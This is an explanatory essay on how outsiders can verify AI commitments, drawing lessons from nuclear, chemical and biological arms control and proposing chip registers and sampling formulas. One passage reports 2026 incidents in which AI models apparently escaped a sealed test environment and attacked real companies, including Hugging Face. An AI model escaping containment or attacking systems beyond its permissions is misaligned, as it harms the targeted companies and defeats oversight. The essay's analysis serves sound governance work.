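# Verifying AI commitments: what outside inspection can check and what rests on declaration

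## What it takes to verify a commitment

Governments and companies have made a growing number of promises about artificial intelligence (AI). Some limit how many specialised AI chips a buyer may have. Others concern nuclear launch decisions, or the tests a company runs before it releases a new system. Verification is how an outsider gets evidence of whether such a promise is being kept. The promiser must not control that evidence. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades learning to check on each other despite their mutual distrust.

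Writers use "verification" in different senses. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use it for any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement, including reporting and monitoring. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) defines it more narrowly as the judgement political leaders make about compliance after monitoring has gathered the information, though he does not keep to this definition himself. The broad sense suits AI better because many of the checks involve companies and auditors but no political leaders.

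### One site, 10,000 chips

Suppose a company buys AI chips under a government licence that forbids it to pass them on, and it tells the government that a certain site holds 10,000 of them. That statement is a declaration. If officials then track the site's monthly electricity use, they are monitoring it. If they go inside, count the racks and read serial numbers, they are inspecting it. In an audit, the company gives an outside firm agreed access to its records and stock, and the firm reports whether the company's claims meet a stated standard. Verification includes all of these and the final judgement of whether the evidence fits the promise.

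Enforcement starts after that, for example when the government withdraws the licence. It needs its own name because a government can be certain of a breach and still do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* records that many Cold War critics of arms treaties argued that the United States would lack the means or the will to respond even if it detected Soviet violations.

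The Foreign Service Journal (2009) described an on-site inspection as essentially a snapshot of one time and place. Without monitoring, inspectors could miss it if someone moved the 10,000 chips the next morning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore pairs inspection with tools for sustained checking in its proposals for drones and other military machines. One such tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the software that inspectors approved. If anyone alters the software later, a new hash of it will not match the original.

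### Why collect a declaration from someone you do not trust

An inspector who enters a building without a declaration can only report what she finds there. If the company has declared 10,000 chips by serial number, she can check whether they are all there. Suppose it has secretly sold 500 of them, or 5 per cent. She picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 60 are still on site is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent, so she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing, provided that the company cannot fake the serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors also start from figures declared by the side they are inspecting. Ifft describes how, under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the host gave each inspection team detailed numbers of the missiles, bombers and warheads at the site before it began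 work.

A declaration also changes what counts as a breach. Suppose officials find 2,000 chips at a second site. Without a declaration, they would have to show that the company meant to use the chips for a forbidden purpose. If the company was required to declare all its chips and left these out, the omission is itself a breach. Ifft makes the same point about weapons, where an object that a party should have declared but did not becomes illegal for that reason alone.

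The sample of 60 tests whether the entries on the list are true, but it cannot show that the list is complete. Ifft ranks the search for undeclared objects and activities among the hardest jobs in verification, and notes that the world learned of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment from a dissident group. For AI, Harack and colleagues look partly to methods that don't need a state's cooperation, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, to find sites the state has left off its list.

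Some commitments rest on declaration alone. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads at the end of 2012, but they did not agree on which warheads counted. Each side declared its own number and, according to the Congressional Research Service, neither could confirm the other's. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, argued that detailed checks were unnecessary because the treaty only wrote down cuts that both sides had already announced. That argument is reasonable where it is true, but it is much weaker where a party could gain a good deal by secretly exceeding the limit, which is the usual worry about AI.

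### Chips, compute and weights

AI chips are processors designed to do the huge amount of simple arithmetic that AI models require. Large operators house thousands of them in data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling.

Compute is the calculation that the chips do. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

Training produces or changes a model. A computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question.

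A model's weights are its internal numbers, stored in files that people can copy. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it again.

A little arithmetic ties these terms together. If each chip in the invented case can do 10^15 operations a second, and in practice reaches 40 per cent of that, then over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) the site performs

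10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. A chip count puts a ceiling on how much training a site can do in a given time, but it does not show how the company used the compute, which could have gone into one large training run or into three months of answering customers.

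Harack and colleagues base most of their proposals on chips because chips are physical, which makes them easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. They caution that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and that better algorithms may draw much more capability from the same compute, so a limit on compute can become less effective over time at limiting what a model can do.

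### Five kinds of commitment

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* sorts arms control by the stage at which it applies. Some agreements block access to a technology, some ban or cap the weapons, and some govern only how armies use them in war. AI commitments divide similarly, with a couple of additions that come from how companies develop and sell software.

Limits on making and holding set how many objects a party may produce, keep or transfer. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 model, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

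Limits on an activity cover what a party does with such objects, and the standard proposal is a cap on large training runs. Few firm commitments of this sort exist, and the example here is only a request for the means to check a limit that nobody had yet agreed to. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

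A restriction on use lets a party have a technology but prohibits some of its applications. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Promises about process commit a company to steps such as testing, securing and reporting. In July 2023, seven American AI companies told the White House they would test the security of their systems internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks.

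The remaining kind of commitment concerns what a model can or will do. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave, including requests they should refuse. Like most promises about behaviour, it is closer to a statement of intent than to a guarantee, because developers cannot yet fully predict what their models will do.

One document can contain several kinds of commitment, and it helps to consider them separately. If the licence in the invented case also banned military use of the same 10,000 chips, the inspector could not tell from her list of serial numbers whether the company obeyed.

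### Who checks whom

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) point out that writers on AI often borrow from two nuclear arrangements as if they were one. The first is the safeguards system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors work inside a country to confirm that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, and they aim to detect promptly any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. A state fails by refusing safeguards or by being caught violating them. Under this system, an international body checks the operators of particular facilities. Panda and McKeon note that AI writers usually have this model in mind for training and inference compute within a country.

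The second arrangement is treaty verification between rival states. It can be very intrusive or entirely remote, depending on what the states have agreed to limit. Noncompliance means that one party observes the other doing something inconsistent with the agreement. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that US–Russian treaties created commissions where the two sides could discuss their suspicions, but usually no independent organisation to collect data or settle disputes. Each state analysed the evidence and reached its own verdict, sometimes on political grounds.

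The difference affects how much access a party will allow. An inspector from a rival state works for the people the host wants to keep secrets from. Lamberth and Scharre, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, write that the openness that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in an arms race or a war. This trade-off has limited what states could promise. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, so their 1963 treaty exempted underground tests and covered only those that each side could detect from outside.

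AI adds two more kinds of checking, both commercial. An auditor checks a company, normally under a contract that fixes what the auditor may see. A supplier checks a customer, as when an AI company sells access to a model on condition that the customer not use it for certain tasks. The supplier may be able to see what the customer asks the model to do if it runs on the supplier's own servers, but may see nothing if the customer runs it on its own machines.

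### How good is good enough

No inspection scheme catches every violation, so the parties need to know which ones it must catch. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), in a defence of New START, used a definition of effective verification from Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator. Under this definition, if one side exceeds the limits in a militarily significant way, the other must be able to detect it in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Small or harmless breaches may go undetected. When Nitze testified to the US Senate in 1988 in support of the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, he claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence", and he credited the treaty's clear wording as well as its inspections.

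Some officials in the Reagan administration thought this too lenient. They wanted to detect lesser violations as well, because a country that freely breaks small rules is harder to trust on its other promises. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk supports their view. The 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited a radar at that location, but Podvig and Woolf judge that it had little value for defending Soviet territory, so stopping it would have denied the Soviet Union hardly any military benefit. The United States pursued the matter anyway, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

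Applying Nitze's standard to AI requires knowing how large a breach matters and how soon the violator would benefit from it. As a working figure for size, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, but AI has no agreed equivalent in chips or FLOP. The standard can still be divided into four questions that apply to any of the five kinds of commitment.

1. Is there something to observe? Chips and data centres are physical objects, whereas a promise about a model's future behaviour leaves an outsider with little beyond test results. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons they expect only limited success even then.

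2. Who controls the evidence? Serial numbers that an inspector reads off the racks are worth more than a spreadsheet from the company, and a satellite picture needs no permission at all. Most evidence about what goes on inside a computer starts out in the hands of the party under scrutiny.

3. Could a breach look like compliance? A missing chip leaves a gap on the list. A chip that does forbidden work may look, from outside the building, just like one that does permitted work.

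4. Would detection come in time? At the invented site a large training run takes 90 days, so an inspector who visits once a year could easily arrive after it has finished. By then the weights exist and the company may have copied them elsewhere. She could prove the breach and still have no way to take back what the company gained from it.

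## Bans on use compared with bans on making and keeping weapons

Anyone who polices a ban on using a weapon has the same problem as the inspector who visits once a year, and may learn of a breach only after it is over. The usual solution in arms control is to limit the weapons themselves, and the argument for this has three premises.

1. A stock persists, whereas a use is an event. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden store of nerve gas. If the store sits there for ten years, the chance that they find it at some point is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. A gas attack may be over in an hour.

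2. Outsiders can count a stock before it has hurt anyone. If they find 500 tonnes more than the limit allows, they can still demand its destruction. If they find traces of the gas in a victim's blood, all they can do is punish.

3. A ban on use leaves the means in place. A state that has kept its promise for thirty years, and kept its shells as well, can break the promise as fast as it can give the order. Others know that it complies only until it stops. A state with no shells would first have to build a factory and fill new ones, and somebody might notice.

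The standard conclusion is that limits on making and holding are easier to verify than restrictions on use.

This argument, however, mixes the question of whether an outsider will find out about a breach at all with the question of whether she will find out early enough to act. Inspectors can count a stock before anyone fires it, and a state would need time to rebuild one, but these are both reasons to expect an earlier warning. Only the point about persistence bears on whether anyone finds out, and it is incomplete because an event that lasts an hour can leave traces for weeks.

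### Poison gas under two treaties

Poison gas is a useful test case because states banned its use long before they banned making and keeping it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It had no inspectors, and members could lawfully make and store as much gas as they liked. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying that the Protocol would no longer bind them if another country broke it. A state that planned to retaliate with gas had to keep some, so a large stockpile did not show that it intended to break the Protocol.

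The Protocol was better observed than its lack of inspectors might suggest. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas during the Second World War, but none of them used it against the others' armies. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this kind of wartime restraint mainly to fear of reprisal. They cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance. A ban enforced by the threat of reprisal needs very little verification, because an army attacked with gas will almost certainly know it.

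The Geneva Protocol failed where the victim could not retaliate with chemical weapons. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the Protocol. Both cases were publicly known at the time. In 1984 a team sent to Iran by the UN Secretary-General confirmed the presence of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun, but Iraq kept using gas for another four years.

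In *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of arms control across 24 weapon technologies, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the negotiators of the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only use to get around a detection problem. Peaceful and military chemistry were hard to tell apart, so the Protocol covered only the most observable part, gas on a battlefield. On this reading, the use ban came first because it was easier to check, which is awkward for the standard argument.

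The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Members must declare their stocks and production plants and then destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to watch the destruction and to make routine visits to civilian plants that handle listed chemicals.

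The convention allows challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can demand one at short notice, at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse, though it can negotiate how much the inspectors see once they arrive. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours.

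By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapon its members had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes of agent. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Nobody could have compiled such a figure under the Geneva Protocol, which did not require states to declare their weapons. The standard argument holds up well, at least for declared stocks.

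A challenge inspection can look for undeclared stocks, but as far as the public record shows, no member has ever requested one, although some have suspected others of cheating. The United States has for years accused Russia of keeping an undeclared programme. After someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury but did not demand to see a Russian laboratory. One likely explanation is that a few kilograms of agent are easy to move, and an inspection that finds nothing makes the accused look innocent.

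Syria is the clearest case of an incomplete declaration. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which the OPCW saw removed or destroyed. OPCW inspectors had been asking about gaps in the declaration for years, but the proof that the gaps mattered came from an attack in April 2017, when sarin, a nerve agent, killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

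### When the act is easier to see than the weapon

The attack on Khan Shaykhun illustrates the first serious objection to the standard argument, that some acts are far more conspicuous than the stocks behind them. Nuclear testing is the best example. Seismometers on other continents can detect an underground test, while an outsider would have great difficulty detecting a warhead in a small bunker from a few hundred metres away.

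Seismologists have a rule of thumb that connects the size of an explosion to the size of the tremor. For a test in hard rock it is roughly

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

so a one-kiloton explosion, small by nuclear standards, registers at about 4.4. The next job is to tell it from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions at once, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slide past each other. The explosion therefore produces strong compression waves for its size and comparatively weak waves along the surface. Earthquakes also tend to start much deeper than anyone can drill.

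Nuclear tests used to be harder to identify from a distance. Daley, in *War on the Rocks* (August 2026), recalls that the dispute over inspections in 1963 mattered because seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. By the time states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they were ready to rely on a worldwide network of sensors, which Panda and McKeon give as their example of entirely remote verification. The network operates even though the treaty has not entered into force. It was only partly finished when North Korea carried out its first test in October 2006, with a yield of less than a kiloton by most estimates. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the test, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with it.

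A cheat could try to hide a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, where the air cushions the blast and can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70. By the rule of thumb above, one kiloton would then register at about magnitude 3.1, among many small earthquakes and mining explosions. Digging such a cavity in secret is a big job, and the tester would also have to keep radioactive gas from leaking out. The method works only for small explosions, so compliance with a test ban is uncertain below a certain size of explosion, while cheating above that size is very hard to hide.

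Chemical attacks leave a different kind of evidence. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. A UN team already in the city to investigate earlier allegations began collecting soil, rocket fragments, and survivors' blood and urine within days. On 16 September it reported clear and convincing evidence that someone had used sarin on a fairly large scale. The team established this even though Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and was bound only by the Geneva Protocol, which has no inspectors.

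Seismic monitoring can detect a nuclear test before most of the harm occurs, because a state tests a device mainly to learn something it will use later. At Ghouta, detection came after people had already been killed. The location of a nuclear test also usually identifies the country responsible. The UN team at Ghouta could show that the rockets had carried sarin, but it had no mandate to decide who fired them, and governments argued about that for years.

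### A ban on holding that nobody could check

The second objection is that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and no standing means of verification. It prohibits members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, so by the standard argument it should be easier to verify than the Geneva Protocol. A member that suspects another can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did before it.

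The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it sat inside Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of employees that officially made vaccines and other medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders learned the size of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

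The premise that a stock persists does not hold for biological weapons, because a state can keep a few frozen vials and grow the rest when it wants them. A bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies about a millionfold in ten hours if it has enough food. Counting equipment does not help much either, because the same fermenter, to use Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. The convention therefore could not simply ban the equipment or the organisms. It bans them in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a given vial is legal depends on what its owner means to do with it. Although the convention limits making and holding, an inspector would have to judge intentions, as she would under a restriction on use.

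Members tried to add a verification system. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol with declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. Daley does not blame the technology alone for the failure, and also lists political disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. That seems right, but most of those disputes were bitter because weapons work and ordinary medicine use the same rooms and machines.

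A ban on possessing weapons also doesn't guarantee inspections. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions require members to be open about eliminating their stockpiles but have no formal inspections. Part of the record that people credit to the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on possession is due to the budget and staff of its inspection body, the OPCW.

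### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe offer two variables that better classify the cases above, which do not divide by whether a treaty bans use or possession.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian activity. The outsider judges by the technology's physical features, how much of their development the military and civilian versions share, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, but a military drone may look exactly like a commercial one.

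Integration is the number of different jobs a technology does in the armed forces and the economy. If a technology is highly integrated, inspecting one weapon may expose others that work on the same principles or are in the same building. It may also show a rival which factories the host would use in wartime. Nuclear plants do only a few jobs and are mostly separate from everything else, so inspecting one reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

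Outsiders have to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and the host has more to lose from that scrutiny if the technology is highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes, counting a technology twice if it changed character over time, and found the following pattern.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
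| **Few uses** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with little trouble over dual use. | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology and chemical weapons. Several agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. |
| **Many uses** | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, which relied on intelligence or on tightly restricted inspections. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

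They call the bottom right-hand box the dead zone. The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed because of its verification problems.

The history of ballistic missile limits shows how changes in a technology can make an agreement easier to verify. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and pads as the military, so Washington asked to inspect both and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s space launchers and military missiles had become easier to tell apart. The launchers were larger, burned liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while the military was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better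 satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue from declassified intelligence estimates that the main change was in the rockets.

Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to classify by purpose. Early satellites each did one recognisable job. Later craft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft able to dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon. American officials thought this absurd but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections close enough to help would reveal too much. Three rounds of talks failed in about ten years.

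The standard conclusion that bans on making and keeping weapons are easier to verify than bans on use holds if the weapon looks different from its civilian counterparts, or if inspectors can examine it closely without learning much else. Otherwise, a ban on possession may be no easier to check than a ban on use, and may well be harder if the use is conspicuous.

The table is limited evidence. Vaynman and Volpe graded each technology high or low by weighing several features against each other, and other scholars might grade some of them differently. The most favourable box contains only two episodes. Politics also mattered in every case, and Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology has an effect of its own. The missile and satellite histories are stronger evidence because in each the two rival states stayed the same while the technology changed.

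### Counting neutrons

A measurement can sometimes distinguish two similar objects. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads. The treaty did not ban the SS-25, a Soviet missile with a single warhead and an intercontinental range.

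Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles as having an identical first stage, but the treaty's sixth article only allows a permitted missile to have one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. In either case, the Soviet Union had an obvious way to cheat. It was turning old SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and both missiles travelled in closed canisters, so it might have kept some SS-20s and called them SS-25s.

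The inspectors dealt with this by counting neutrons. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons continuously, and some of them pass through the wall of a canister. Three warheads side by side produce more neutrons than one, in a different pattern along the canister's length. Without anyone opening the canister, an inspector could take readings at agreed points on the outside and compare them with what a single warhead should produce.

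The measurement was a proxy, because the treaty limited missiles by range and the inspectors inferred a missile's type from the number of warheads it carried. It was a good proxy because the Soviet side could not easily fake it and because a neutron count alone reveals little about a warhead's design. Even so, neither government wanted the other's inspectors around indefinitely. Vaynman and Volpe note that officials on both sides worried about what else the inspectors might observe. The treaty ended the inspections after a set period and left later checking to national intelligence.

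Negotiators can also ask for visible differences that do not yet exist. The SALT II agreement of 1979, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, relied in part on "functionally related observable differences." If two aircraft of the same family fell under different rules, their owner had to build them so that an outsider could see which one could carry out the restricted mission. Distinguishability therefore depends partly on engineering, and states that want an agreement can spend money to improve it.

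### Where AI falls

A large data centre is fairly easy to recognise from outside because of the power and cooling it needs, and its chips come from a few suppliers. Daley therefore places computing clusters somewhere between fixed missiles, which other states can find and count, and biotechnology, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary industry.

The same cluster may do permitted research, run commercial products, analyse intelligence and serve a military programme, and by Vaynman and Volpe's four tests these activities are very hard to tell apart. They can use the same chips, and a military model may share nearly all of its training with a commercial one and run in the same racks. An operator can also switch a server to different work by loading a different file, whereas a shipyard needs months to turn a merchant vessel into a poor warship. Lamberth and Scharre argue similarly that a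 state could pass an inspection of weapons whose legality depends on their software, then install an update after the inspectors had left.

Help Net Security contrasts verifying AI with verifying the INF Treaty. A missile canister gives off neutrons, but a model's weights and code give off no comparable signal from which an outsider could judge whether the model will escalate a conflict. The contrast is fair for a model's behaviour but less so for the amount of computing, which leaves a physical footprint, and Help Net Security suggests starting with that.

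Integration is also high. AI already has many military and commercial uses, so inspecting a cluster's workings closely could reveal a good deal about both. This is a severe form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described for arms control in general. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to land in the dead zone. They suggest that states concentrate on managing behaviour, which the standard argument ranks second, and worry less about limiting capabilities. They accept that others could then respond only after the damage is done.

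How well that advice works depends on who can see the behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre think states could agree on how an autonomous naval vessel should act near other ships, because the crews of those ships would be watching. They doubt that a rival could observe what part AI plays in nuclear command. Much AI use is closer to the second case. The sarin at Ghouta left traces in soil and blood that the attacker did not control, but when an intelligence agency uses a model to sort intercepted phone calls, most of the traces are in the log files of whoever runs the model.

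Two incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrate this. Daalder recounts in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* how Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment three times and attacked real companies' systems. Anthropic found this in its own logs, which it was checking only because OpenAI had just reported a similar escape. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. Hugging Face could establish that an attack had happened, much as the UN team did at Ghouta, but tracing it to OpenAI's models required OpenAI's records.

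Another possibility is to base a rule on what outsiders can observe, even if it then covers more than the weapons that cause concern. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones, whether simple or intelligent, because a rule that banned only intelligent swarms would be nearly impossible to check. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, although the real worry was nuclear warheads, because a rule that covered only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify.

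Such a rule also restricts harmless uses. This was a minor drawback for missiles, since few people have a peaceful use for one, but it is a much larger one for AI chips. A cap on all large clusters would be relatively easy to check, but it would restrict drug research and customer service as much as weapons work. Outsiders can count chips before they do harm, but this supports such a rule less strongly than it did for nerve gas, because a data centre has thousands of harmless uses and a tonne of sarin has hardly any.

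### Does the nuclear precedent transfer?

Many people who want international control of AI start from the nuclear example. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which argues against this approach, names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have cited the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, as a guide. Daalder defends the comparison. Governments do not let private companies build or own nuclear weapons, and they put civilian nuclear technology under an elaborate international regime. He finds it indefensible that they leave AI almost unregulated when its own makers compare it to weapons material.

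Panda disagrees about how far the comparison applies. He and Christopher LaRoche argue in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in Russian translation by Minval Politika in 2026, that nuclear history can serve as inspiration but not as a template. They give four reasons. Inspectors can track and account for nuclear material far better than for the components of AI. Governments built the bomb and still control it, while private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI. Nuclear technology has a limited range of uses, while AI is entering almost every part of the economy. Finally, AI has had no equivalent of the atomic bombings of 1945 to turn fear into political action.

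War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve. Inspectors can check a limit on holding warheads by counting them, because their owners guard them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so there is no single holder to inspect.

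Panda and LaRoche also think admirers give the nuclear system too much credit. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and only nine have them today. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, and the cost largely put off Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to withstand outside pressure, and they got it. On this account, the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence for what inspections alone can do. This is a good reason not to expect an AI agency to stop a determined government, but it does not show that inspections were useless, because outside pressure depends on knowing which states to press.

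Vaynman and Volpe's history shows that civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were no easier to tell apart than those of AI, though critics of the analogy often stress only that AI is dual-use. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. In 1967 a senior American official argued that other states could often locate nuclear facilities on their own but could seldom learn what went on inside without inspection. Data centres are in almost exactly the same position now. Nuclear inspections became acceptable because the technology was isolated from other industries. During the treaty negotiations, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they had only nuclear secrets in mind. A government that let foreign inspectors look closely at its largest AI clusters would expose much more than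 one industry. This is the nuclear model's weakest point, so any scheme that borrows from the IAEA needs a way to show inspectors the forbidden activity and little else.

Daley takes a middle position and calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers well-tested ways to think about what outsiders can observe, how much access they need and how much doubt a government can tolerate. But the bargain behind the nuclear treaties may not be available for AI. Some of those treaties rested on rough equality and on each side's knowledge that the other could destroy it. If the leader in AI expects a lasting advantage, it has little reason to let a rival watch its progress, and better monitoring won't change that. Daley thinks an agreement is more plausible where neither side is confident that a lead would last.

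Panda accepts more of the nuclear precedent when the subject is verification alone. He and McKeon write that nuclear experience can help AI specialists turn technical work into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions, because the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political even when technology was also a constraint. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before international frameworks. A practical reason to agree is that much of the evidence about AI use is in company records, and a government can require its own companies by law to open their records but needs a rival's consent to see those of the rival's companies.

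## Counting and locating AI chips

Chips are the closest thing in AI to a stock of weapons, because outsiders can count them and a large AI project needs thousands. No states have yet agreed to limit the chips they hold, but researchers have described how outsiders could check such a limit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, from satellite pictures to automatic reports from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how several such methods could support an agreement between the United States and China.

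### From the factory to the register

A chip-holding agreement could work in five steps.

1. Inspectors at the chip factories record how many chips come off the production line.
2. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number, and a central register links the number to an owner and a declared site.
3. Owners notify the register whenever they sell, move or scrap a chip.
4. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and look for tampering.
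5. Between visits, cameras at the site or a mechanism on the chip show whether any chips have left.

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of much more powerful AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their report, inspectors could start the visits almost immediately with current technology. The obstacle is getting the host's permission.

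Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that states have accepted similar intrusions before. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centres would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards.

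The register would also need to record each chip's model, because newer chips do much more work than older ones. Analysts often convert stocks into H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, studied chip smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The largest alleged case in the study involves about 80,000 chips with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s.

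### How many chips to check

The sample of 60 serial numbers in the invented case fits a formula that nuclear inspectors use to work out their sample sizes:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where n is the number of items to check, N is the declared stock, D is the number missing, and β is the chance of missing the fraud that the inspectors are willing to accept. If they choose n of the N items at random, each missing item has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all D of them stay out is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

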